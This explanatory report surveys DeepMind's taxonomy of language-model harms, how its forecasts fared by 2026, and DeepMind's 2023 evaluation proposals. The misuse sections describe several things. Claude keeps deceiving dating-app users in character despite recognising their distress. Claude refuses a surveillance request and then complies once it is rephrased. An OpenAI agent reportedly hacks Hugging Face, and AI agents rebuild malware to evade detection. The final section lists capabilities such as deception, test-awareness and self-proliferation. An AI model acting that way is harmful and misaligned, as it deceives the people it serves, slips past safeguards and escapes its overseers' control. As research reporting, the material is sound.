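# DeepMind's taxonomy of language-model harms and its later turn to frontier risks

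## The 2021 and 2022 taxonomy of language-model harms

On 8 December 2021 DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, published a taxonomy, or classification, of the harms that language models might cause. A language model is a system trained to predict text, which allows it to generate text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about a year later, runs on one. The taxonomy covers 21 risks in six areas, from hate speech to the electricity that data centres use. A peer-reviewed version followed in June 2022.

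The taxonomy deliberately excludes dangers that depend on much more capable AI. DeepMind (Google DeepMind since a 2023 merger) dealt with those elsewhere, and since 2024 it has had separate rules for them, called the Frontier Safety Framework. That makes the taxonomy a useful baseline for what a leading developer thought worth worrying about shortly before language models became consumer products.

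### How the lab drew up the list

In *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) announced the taxonomy and two other papers on the same day. One described Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The other presented a design that looks up passages in a database as it writes, which saves energy in training and makes the output easier to trace to a source. Gopher beat earlier models on a broad exam of academic knowledge, but it also repeated itself, reproduced stereotypes and confidently stated falsehoods. These faults appeared in small and large models alike.

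Much of the material in the taxonomy came from earlier work. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) drew repeatedly on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors had published that March. They cited it on the environmental cost of training, on how a model can keep reflecting the norms of one period after those norms change, and on who benefits from the technology. Their contribution was mostly to cover a wide range of harms and organize them. They worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, so nearly all their evidence comes from models of that period or earlier.

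*Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind researchers compiled their list of harms. They first held workshops to think of possible harms, including ones nobody had yet seen. They then filled the gaps by reading technical work on safety and benchmarks, gender studies, political science, reports from civil society groups and news stories. All 23 authors worked at DeepMind, and three also had university affiliations. They acknowledged that the list needed more outside perspectives, and the 2021 version specifically mentions affected communities. The lack of these perspectives seems a real limitation in a document about harm to marginalised groups.

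The taxonomy labels a risk "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if it had not yet appeared in them but the authors thought it likely enough to merit attention. They did not apply the distinction very strictly. In 2021 they classed cheap disinformation as anticipated, although they also reported that a college student had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a fake blog post that reached first place on the website Hacker News. They classed gender stereotyping by digital assistants as observed based on studies of voice assistants, although most of these assistants did not run on language models at the time.

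### The six risk areas

The first risk area (discrimination, exclusion and toxicity) arises because a language model learns to imitate its training text. If the text contains slurs and stereotypes, a model that imitates it well will reproduce them. In one study of analogies, GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. DeepMind proposed curating and documenting the training text, then fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It also warned that fixes can backfire. A filter meant to protect a group can silence it, for example, because toxic-speech detectors wrongly flag African American English more often than other English.

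Information hazards are harms from true statements. They occur when a model reveals private or dangerous information that its training text contained or that it can infer. Leaks of private data are the taxonomy's clearest example of a harm that can be traced from cause to remedy.

Suppose that a web page lists someone's name, employer and home address. The person need not have put it there; a data breach or a hostile acquaintance will do. A developer copies the page along with a large part of the web. Training then adjusts the parameters so as to raise the probability that the model assigns to this text, and that probability is a product of next-word predictions:

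p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Here w₁ to w_T are the words of the page in order, and each factor is the probability of one word given the words before it. To raise the product for this page, training has to raise the probability of the street name given the person's name and employer. When a user later types the name and employer, the model continues with likely next words and may output the address.

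A language model can disclose private information without anyone intending it to. The taxonomy relies on a 2021 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who sampled text from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples were word-for-word copies of training text, and some contained phone numbers or email addresses. Larger models memorised more. In South Korea, the company ScatterLab released a chatbot, Lee Luda, that disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers. A class action followed, and the company had to pay a fine for using people's data without consent.

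Weidinger and colleagues suggested removing the data at the source. Redaction works where a filter recognises the private detail, which is hard to ensure across text scraped from the web. The alternative is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one individual from the result of a computation. In its standard form, a training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of possible trained models,

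P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record in its training data. If the parameters ε and δ are small, the model would have come out much the same without the record, so it cannot reveal much about it. Developers usually achieve this by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise at every step. The noise makes the model less accurate, and a guarantee for one record gives much weaker protection to an address that appears on fifty pages. By 2022 researchers had managed to fine-tune only small models this way, and the taxonomy left open whether the technique would work for training a large model on web text from scratch. Deleting a person's record also doesn't stop a model from correctly guessing, say, that person's sexual orientation from patterns in what other people write. The taxonomy therefore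 treated inference as a separate, anticipated risk.

Misinformation harms arise because training rewards likely text, which may not be true. Even a perfectly accurate training set would not solve this, because a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still assign a high probability to "Leila owns a cat". In one alarming example, medical practitioners testing a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 asked, in the role of a patient, whether they should kill themselves, and it replied "I think you should". The proposed remedies included models that look up and cite sources, and models that decline to answer in sensitive domains. The researchers doubted that larger models alone would fix the problem. They also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it.

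The fourth area, malicious uses, covers harms that people cause intentionally. Besides disinformation, the authors listed fraud, harmful code, and surveillance and censorship. They cited a suggestion by the creators of a GPT-3-based programming assistant that such tools might lower the cost of malware that changes its features to avoid detection. The main mitigation was to limit access to models and monitor their use. The authors also considered tools that detect machine-written text, but noted that the same paragraph could serve a novelist or a propagandist, and that learning the user's purpose may require intruding on their privacy.

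Human-computer interaction harms come from conversation itself. People tend to treat a system that talks like a person as if it were one, even when they know it isn't, and may then trust it too much or tell it too much. In one experiment, participants disclosed more private information to a "human-like" chatbot than to a "machine-like" one. The mitigations suggested in the taxonomy include filtering out some kinds of statement, such as a chatbot's references to its "self", and designing products more carefully, for example by giving assistants voices without an obvious gender.

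The last area covers the environment, jobs and access to the technology. These harms depend on how widely people use language models and on who benefits, so the authors found them hard to forecast. Their evidence on energy was indirect. Amazon's cloud division had attributed 90% of its customers' demand for machine learning to running models and the rest to training, which suggested that running widely used models would eventually take more energy than training them. The authors recommended more efficient models, sustainable energy and better carbon pricing, but warned that cheaper computation might lead people to do more of it. They thought mass unemployment was relatively unlikely in the short to medium term and worried more about inequality, with a few well-paid jobs developing the technology and many badly paid ones checking its output.

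### What changed between the two versions

The peer-reviewed paper keeps the six areas but renames two and regroups several risks. The table gives the number of observed risks followed by the number of anticipated ones.

| Risk area in 2021 | Name in 2022 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | 4 + 0 | 4 + 0 |
| Information hazards | Unchanged | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
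| Misinformation harms | Unchanged | 3 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| Malicious uses | Unchanged | 0 + 4 | 1 + 3 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Unchanged | 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental and socioeconomic harms | 2 + 2 | 1 + 3 |
| Total | | 21 | 20 |

Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had identified 21 risks, the same number as in 2021, but the 2022 paper has headings for only 20. They had removed two risks by folding nudging users towards unethical acts into the broader risk of material harm from bad information, and by merging three privacy and secrecy risks into two. They had also added one by separating manipulation by human-like chatbots from the loss of private information. The figure of 21 was probably left over from the 2021 version.

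The label for disinformation also changed from "anticipated" to "observed", which the evidence already supported in 2021. Unequal access to the benefits of language models was relabeled from "observed" to "anticipated".

The change most relevant to later events is in one heading, which referred to code for "cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use" in 2021 but only to cyber security threats in 2022. The weapons in the 2021 passage were autonomous systems that run on software, and the passage does not discuss chemical or biological weapons. The word "weapons" may have been dropped from the heading only because the peer-reviewed 2022 conference paper is much shorter. But someone who read only that paper would not learn that the lab had connected language models with weapons.

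### What the authors left out

Weidinger and colleagues set out their exclusions at the start of the 2021 report:

- harms from building and training models, such as the working conditions of the people who label data, the supply chain for hardware, and most of the environmental cost of training
- risks that depend on a specific application
- risks from multimodal systems, which combine language with images or robotics, for example
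- risks that depend on capabilities "several years in the future", for instance because they lie several step changes beyond the best existing models
- risks that depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2014

The 2021 paper also leaves out the benefits of language models, so its taxonomy cannot be used to judge whether a model does more good than harm. The 2022 version has much the same limits on scope, but explicitly makes an exception for general chatbots.

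The authors wanted to practise foresight, and they marked ten risks as anticipated, so their decision to exclude future capabilities is awkward. Leaving out a capability because it is several years away requires a forecast of when it will arrive, and they gave no dates and no method for making one. They found their anticipated risks largely by considering which harms from chatbots, recommendation systems or industrial robots language models might repeat. This is a sensible way to find familiar problems in a new setting, but it is much less likely to find a danger with no precedent in older technology.

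A few passages nevertheless touch on frontier risks. The authors expected coding assistants to need less and less human help as models grew, and thought a future model might piece together a military strategy from scattered data. They also cited an experiment in which two artificial agents, negotiating in ordinary language, learned to deceive each other although nobody had designed them to. They used this result to support a concern that chatbots could manipulate their users, but a researcher concerned with whether AI systems will pursue the aims their developers intended might have classified it differently.

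The narrow scope is defensible because a list built on evidence that readers can check is more useful to someone deciding how to release a model like Gopher than a list that includes speculation. The authors also referred readers to existing work on longer-term dangers, including a 2021 paper led by Zac Kenton, one of the 23 authors, so the lab was clearly not ignoring the subject. The short time horizon is harder to defend. The authors observed that language-model research was turning into products quickly, which left outsiders little time to spot problems. If that was true, a horizon of less than "several years" was short for a document meant to prompt early action.

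### When is a model safe enough?

The taxonomy does not define when a developer has done enough to reduce a risk. In 2021 the authors asked when a model is "fair enough", and in 2022 they changed the phrase to "safe enough", but they left the question open both times. They argued that somebody has to set a threshold, because measurements mean little without one.

Weidinger and colleagues gave several reasons why it is difficult to set standards for language models. People disagree about what counts as unacceptably toxic speech, so setting a threshold means taking sides in a political dispute. It is also unclear whose views should count for a given product. Standards may need revising as norms change, or benchmarks will lock in the values of their time, just as models can. Weidinger and colleagues wanted a broad range of people to take part, but did not say how to settle disagreements among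 them. They also argued that higher-stakes uses need stricter standards, and that developers should perhaps not use language models in some very high-stakes domains, where nobody may be able to give the necessary assurance.

The authors were firmer about who should reduce the risks. They assigned much of the responsibility to developers, because few outsiders could study the models directly and the organisations that trained them often built the products too. This is uncomfortable because the companies with the duty to act would also, by default, decide when they had done enough. DeepMind later published its own thresholds, but for dangerous capabilities rather than for fairness or toxicity.

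### Criticism and use by others

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest check on the taxonomy's coverage. It collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Its categories started from DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy, and the first six domains still resemble that taxonomy's six risk areas. When the researchers scored each document for coverage, the 2021 and 2022 versions of the taxonomy each covered 13 of the 24 subdomains, against a typical figure of eight, so DeepMind's list was unusually broad by this measure.

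The gap is in the seventh domain, the safety and failures of AI systems, which Slattery and colleagues found in neither version. This domain includes AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones and AI with dangerous capabilities. A fair objection is that a taxonomy described as "comprehensive" should not omit a domain that more than three quarters of the documents discuss.

The taxonomy was explicitly limited to current models and referred readers elsewhere for other risks. That is a reasonable explanation for leaving out superintelligence, but a weaker one for two other items in the same domain, unreliable performance under unusual conditions and the difficulty of explaining a model's output, since both were ordinary problems in 2021. The taxonomy discussed them as things that make other harms worse or harder to fix, but gave neither its own entry. Its stated scope also doesn't explain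 the absence of competitive pressure between AI developers, which the scoring also found. That omission is a little awkward because the list was written entirely inside an AI developer.

Leaving out specific applications also made the taxonomy less useful for judging risk in a particular setting. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) makes the general point that some risks are common to many models while others appear only in certain contexts or conditions. A hospital considering a chatbot can learn from the taxonomy that false medical information is a hazard, but not how likely or serious it would be on its own wards.

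Other researchers have turned the taxonomy into tests. In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to help write 939 questions that a responsible model should refuse or push back on. They put the questions to six models and judged the replies. Meta's LLaMA-2 did best at not following the risky instructions, and the Chinese model ChatGLM2 did worst. The researchers arranged the questions under the taxonomy's first five areas and dropped the sixth, on jobs, access and the environment. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a paper on warning chatbot users about risks as they arise, makes a similar cut on the grounds that one generally cannot establish job losses or environmental costs from a single conversation.

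That is a sound reason for any one test, but it reduces the taxonomy to the harms that show up in a chat window. Weidinger and colleagues had warned in 2022 that existing benchmarks would miss some of the risks on their list. They called for studies of how people use these systems, including anthropological fieldwork.

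## How the anticipated harms turned out

Weidinger and colleagues forecast in 2022 that more of their "anticipated" risks would become "observed" over time. By December 2026 this had clearly happened for three of the ten, all of them malicious uses. The evidence on the other seven is partial or thin.

In this section, a risk counts as observed if there is a documented case or a measured effect involving language models outside the laboratory. It counts as partly observed if the evidence comes only from experiments or covers only part of the risk the taxonomy describes. This is stricter than the taxonomy's own standard, under which a laboratory test of a model could be enough.

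Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from companies that look for abuse of their own products. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases and warns that they are not typical, so they show that a harm exists but not how common it is. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers similar work by Google's security analysts.

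The best evidence on harms that arise in ordinary conversation comes from experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's beliefs and choices. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it seems human. A central study on jobs is *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

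| Risk anticipated in 2022 | Outcome | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring private traits | Partly observed | Claude labelled social media users by location and political leaning for a surveillance platform; accuracy unknown | Anthropic |
| Code for cyber attacks | Observed | Espionage, extortion and automated break-ins | Anthropic; Otto |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | Observed | Fake dating profiles that talked to at least 25,000 people | Anthropic |
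| Surveillance and censorship | Observed | State monitoring of dissidents; for censorship, mainly plans | Anthropic |
| Overreliance on human-like systems | Unclear | Human-like design did not raise trust overall in short, everyday chats | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues |
| Drawing out private information | Partly observed | Some dating-app users disclosed serious illness, but the apps had promised them human company | Anthropic |
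| Nudging, deception and manipulation | Partly observed | A chatbot changed beliefs and choices in experiments | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Inequality and job quality | Partly observed | Lower employment of young people in exposed jobs; no finding on job quality | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| Undermining creative economies | Unclear | A fake news site used Claude to rewrite real journalism; effect on publishers' income unknown | Anthropic |
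| Unequal access | Unclear | A block on GPT-4o in China, which is a different barrier from the cost and skill problems the taxonomy describes | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues |

The malicious uses may have ranked first partly because people are paid to look for them. A developer can check a suspicious account by reading its logs, but can't learn from logs that novelists as a group are earning less.

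### Cyber attacks

The 2022 paper mentioned malware that changes its features to avoid detection, and this forecast has come true fairly literally. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were already using AI-enabled malware that alters its behaviour as it runs. Anthropic later found a group that had automated the whole process of evading detection. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until none did. Public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage actor.

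Defenders usually slow an attacker down by publishing ways to recognise its tools, so they lose much of their advantage if the attacker can easily rebuild them. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

Criminals used similar methods. Anthropic suspects several of them were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One suspected affiliate broke into a software supplier and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

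People still chose the targets in these operations and reviewed what the agents stole. In November 2026 Google's analysts reported what they believe was the first attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. As Otto describes it, a system the analysts named "exploit_agent" monitors widely used software for security fixes. When a fix appears, the system compares the code before and after, identifies the flaw, writes an attack and runs it against sites that may not have installed the fix. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The analysts did not name a group, but they inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian.

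Google also counted 22 exploited "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in August 2026, against a monthly average of eight in 2025. The rise is not a good measure of AI's effect, because exploit_agent works from published fixes, so the flaws it attacks are no longer zero-days. The count may also have risen because defenders got better at spotting attacks. The individual operations are enough evidence to call this risk observed.

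### Fraud and surveillance

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to help fraudsters by writing persuasive, personalised text at scale and by keeping up a conversation with a victim. According to Anthropic, a studio based in China did both with Claude, which it used to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

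The apps advertised their service as fully human. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media, since Claude could do neither. Users had a quota of messages and paid for more. The studio instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated, and its software tracked which users had become suspicious.

Claude almost never refused, because each conversation looked like ordinary role play and didn't show the payments. In a few cases Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but it continued in character. These figures measure reach, so they don't show how many people paid or how much they lost.

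The 2022 paper argued that language models could cut the cost of surveillance that had previously needed millions of human analysts. Anthropic's cases fit this closely. In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts, and selected 39 opposition accounts to monitor. One Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious groups used an AI assistant to replace many teams of analysts and produce thousands of investigations a month.

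Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That is only mildly reassuring, because cheaper investigations let a government afford to look into people who were previously not worth an analyst's time.

These cases also tested the taxonomy's main remedy for malicious use, which was to limit and monitor access. Monitoring worked to the extent that Anthropic found and banned the accounts. But the Malian government ran its platform on other models, and Klein said that other actors had moved to open-source models after running into Anthropic's safeguards. The safeguards were also inconsistent. In one case Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, then complied when the user rephrased the request, and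 named ten private citizens as targets for what Chinese security agencies call "control".

The evidence on inferring private traits comes from the same source. A surveillance vendor's platform sent Claude posts in batches of about 25 and prompted it to infer each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. Anthropic banned the account while the platform was still a pilot. The risk is defined as correct inference, and a confidence rating doesn't show that a guess was correct, so "partly observed" seems right. Weidinger and colleagues noted, however, that a wrong guess can do as much damage if somebody acts on it.

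### Manipulation and overreliance

DeepMind has studied manipulation with the kind of research the taxonomy called for. Akbulut and colleagues, including the taxonomy's lead author, Laura Weidinger, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each study covered either public policy, finance or health.

Participants first placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the topic with the chatbot for at least five exchanges, without knowing it had instructions to push them in a particular direction. For half of these people, the researchers also told the chatbot to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they told it not to deceive or make things up. Afterwards participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on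 it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

The chatbot was often more persuasive than the cards, but the pattern depended on the subject:

- On public policy, both versions did better at strengthening people's views and getting them to agree to sign a petition. The manipulative version had no significant advantage over the other.
- On finance, both versions did better at changing people's minds and getting them to stake money. The manipulative version was better only at strengthening a view that people already held.
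- On health, the manipulative version changed more minds than either alternative. The other version was actually worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

The researchers also used a language model to look for manipulative techniques in the policy conversations. It found them in 30.3% of responses when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. But the instructed chatbot had no significantly greater effect on policy views, which suggests that how often a chatbot uses these techniques is a poor predictor of harm. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so developers may not learn much about one country from a test in another.

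It is less clear how much of the effect was manipulation. The comparison group read static cards, so part of the chatbot's advantage may come simply from answering people's questions. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes honest persuasion. The stakes were also low, since the charities were invented and the bonus was a few dollars at most. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot with a hidden goal can change beliefs and small decisions, but not that chatbots manipulate people into serious harm. The dating apps come closer to showing that, but the operator planned the deception, so it belongs under fraud.

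The evidence fits the forecast least well for overreliance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues at Google Research tested most of the steps by which human-like design was supposed to lead to misplaced trust. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, and almost 68% found it somewhat or completely human-like.

The second study assigned 2,400 people in six countries to different versions of the chatbot. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its response speed and showed warmth. People rated it about 0.39 points more human-like than the plainest version on a five-point scale, and sent it more messages. They did not rate it as more competent or intelligent. In a game where they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, they entrusted practically the same amount to both versions on average.

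The effects may have differed between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the human-like version, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one of the human-like designs. These results are suggestive at best, because each version had only about 100 participants per country. A larger problem is that participants talked about everyday matters such as food. Someone who asks a friendly chatbot about chest pain at night is in a very different position, which is closer to the situations the taxonomy was meant to address.

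### Jobs and factual errors

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026).

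In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must be holding young people back there. A fall in exposed jobs alone would not show that AI was the cause. The American researchers and the Banque de France have better evidence because they compared more and less exposed work, but exposed jobs may differ in other ways, such as how sharply employers cut them when borrowing becomes expensive.

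None of the three studies found widespread job losses, so the 2022 judgement that mass unemployment was relatively unlikely in the short to medium term has held up so far. The reasoning was weaker than the result because Weidinger and colleagues relied on evidence from industrial robots. Companies have to buy and install robots one factory at a time, whereas a language model can reach millions of office workers through software they already use. The judgement could also still prove wrong, since they never defined "medium term".

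DeepMind's researchers worried more about inequality, but they also feared that some jobs would become more monotonous and give workers less autonomy. An employment gap among young people is consistent with these concerns but doesn't confirm them.

The other judgement was that larger models alone would probably not fix factual errors. The same paper also lists larger models among the ways to reduce misinformation, apparently because they were expected to help somewhat. The judgement is difficult to test because developers also changed how they trained models and let them search the web, so improvements in accuracy since 2022 cannot be credited to size alone. Models still produce plausible but wrong output. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attacks exploiting those flaws appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did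 not work and were probably written by AI. The judgement looks reasonable, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle it.

### Why the forecast cannot be scored

The outcomes show that the authors were broadly right about direction. Several harms that they had expected did appear, and for cyber attacks, fraud and surveillance the mechanism was close to the one they described. Whether they were accurate is a different question. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given to each event and what happened:

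B = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Weidinger and colleagues described their anticipated risks only as "sufficiently likely to merit attention", which could mean 90% or, since a serious harm can merit attention even when it is unlikely, 30%. If they meant 90% for each risk, the forecasts score 0.57 when only the three observed risks count as having happened, which is much worse than guessing. They score 0.25, the same as guessing, when the four partly observed risks count too. If they meant 30%, the stricter count gives 0.21, which is better than guessing, and the looser count gives 0.37, which is worse. Whether the list was good forecasting therefore depends on probabilities that Weidinger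 and colleagues never gave and on whether partly observed risks count.

Because the taxonomy gives no dates, a risk that has not appeared never counts as a failed forecast, since it may still appear later. The label can change from "anticipated" to "observed", but there is no label for a mistaken prediction. This is acceptable in a document meant to prompt precautions, since a harm that developers prevent would otherwise count against the people who warned of it. But it also means the taxonomy's record will tend to look better over time.

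Checking only the ten risks would miss harms that the list left out. The 2022 paper has no entry for biological misuse, which Anthropic reports on. One researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models to help plan work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals, although Anthropic judged that the models gave mostly clerical help. Otto also mentions an incident in the summer of 2026 in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, apparently without aiming at specific targets. The taxonomy treats cyber attacks as something that people do with a model, so this incident has no obvious place in it.

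## Two evaluation programmes from 2023

Developers need tests to find out whether a particular model will cause the harms on a list. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published two proposals for what to test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) recommended checking models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, October 2023) recommended studying the model itself, the people who use it and the society around it.

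The October paper grew out of the taxonomy, and six of its 13 authors had also worked on the taxonomy. The May paper belongs to a line of research on whether AI systems will do what people intend. Eleven of its 21 authors worked outside Google DeepMind, including at the rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues borrowed their main idea from safety engineering. Engineers used to check each part of a system for faults and treat the sum of these checks as an assessment of the whole. This can work for a fixed industrial process. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued that it fails for complex systems in which people and software interact freely, because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. The October paper applies this argument to AI and divides testing into three layers:

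- Capability tests cover the model and its technical parts, such as its outputs, training data and filters.
- Human interaction tests cover what happens to people who use the model, and whether it works equally well for different groups.
- Systemic impact tests cover effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

False medical advice is a useful illustration of why capability alone does not settle whether harm follows. Doctors can mark a chatbot's answers to a few hundred medical questions and work out how many are wrong. But a patient may spot a mistake, ask a pharmacist or ignore the answer. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, and b is the share of wrong answers that people believe and act on, then the share of answers that lead someone astray is

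h = e · b

Suppose a confident chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, and people follow half of its wrong answers. A cautious chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, but it shows its sources, so people follow only a tenth of its wrong answers. The confident chatbot misleads people in 10 of every 1,000 answers and the cautious one in 5. A capability test measures only the error rate, so it would rank the confident chatbot higher, even though that chatbot misleads people twice as often.

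Measuring b requires an experiment at the human interaction layer. Researchers might give volunteers a description of symptoms, let them consult the chatbot and record what they would do next. The result will probably differ between a nurse and a frightened parent, so a single average could hide who is most at risk.

Neither number measures what happens when millions of people use the same chatbot. Many of them may get the same wrong answer, whereas individual doctors tend to make different mistakes. Wrong advice can also spread to websites that other people consult, and some people may stop trusting good medical information. Researchers could look for these systemic effects by introducing the chatbot in a few hospitals first, or by tracking public trust over several years.

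The October paper makes model developers mainly responsible for testing capabilities, companies that build applications for evaluating human interaction, and governments and other outsiders for evaluating systemic impact. This division seems sensible in principle, but outsiders can't do much without data on how people use a product, and the companies hold most of it.

### A revised list of harms

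Weidinger and colleagues merged several existing lists of harms, including their own, to decide what needed testing. The merged list has six areas and 21 entries, as their earlier list did.

| Risk area in 2022 | Name in October 2023 | Main changes to the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Representation and toxicity harms | Extended to images, audio and video |
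| Information hazards | Information and safety harms | Adds dangerous information, such as how to create a biological hazard |
| Misinformation harms | Unchanged | Adds loss of trust in public information and pollution of sources such as Wikipedia |
| Malicious uses | Malicious use | Adds defamation and weapon development; no entry for surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human autonomy and integrity harms | Adds use of a person's likeness or creative work without consent |
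| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Adds exploitative labour in building AI systems |

Weapons, missing from the 2022 headings, return to the list, and biological hazards appear for the first time. The list also includes the working conditions of data labellers, which the original taxonomy had placed out of scope. Dropping surveillance looks like a mistake in hindsight, since by 2026 it was one of only three anticipated harms that had clearly happened.

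### What existing tests covered

The researchers and their reviewers then collected every relevant evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Each had to have been applied to a generative AI system and consist of either a set of inputs with a way to score the results or a method such as a user study. The team sorted the evaluations by harm, layer and type of output. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% were at the capability layer, 9.1% concerned human interaction and 5.3% concerned systemic impact.

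The October paper does not state in its text how many evaluations it covers. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, a peer-reviewed follow-up by Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), covers more than 200 evaluations published by 15 December 2023. Its search was more systematic and included academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' technical documents, though only in English.

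Weidinger and colleagues identified three gaps in 2023:

- Coverage: several harms had few tests or none, and existing tests were often narrow. Of 83 evaluations of unfair representation, 17% looked at links between gender and occupation, while disability, age, religion and social class got little attention.
- Context: most evaluations examined the model in isolation.
- Type of output: 75% of the evaluations tested text. Only four tested audio, and none tested video.

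The shares by layer are weaker evidence of neglect than they look. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is much cheaper to produce than a study of the labour market, so even a healthy field would have far more benchmarks. The researchers recognised that the number of tests does not show how well the tests cover a harm. The absence of any tests for some problems is stronger evidence of neglect. For example, nobody had a test for whether AI-generated speech was worse in some dialects than in others, although similar problems were well documented in speech recognition systems.

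### Testing for extreme risks

Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with harm on a much larger scale. As a guide, they suggested calling harm "extreme" if it involves tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, or severe disruption to the social and political order, such as a war between states. They considered that a model might cause such harm because people misuse it or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

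Their list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries, and they did not regard it as complete:

- cyber-offense: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems while avoiding detection
- deception: making people believe false statements and keeping track of what to conceal
- persuasion and manipulation: changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they otherwise would not
- political strategy: planning how to gain and use influence among many competing actors
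- weapons acquisition: getting access to weapons or helping to build new ones, including biological weapons
- long-horizon planning: carrying out plans with many dependent steps and adapting to setbacks
- AI development: building new AI systems or making existing ones more dangerous
- situational awareness: distinguishing training and testing from real use, which allows a model to behave differently in each
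- self-proliferation: escaping the developer's control, earning money and renting computers to run more AI systems

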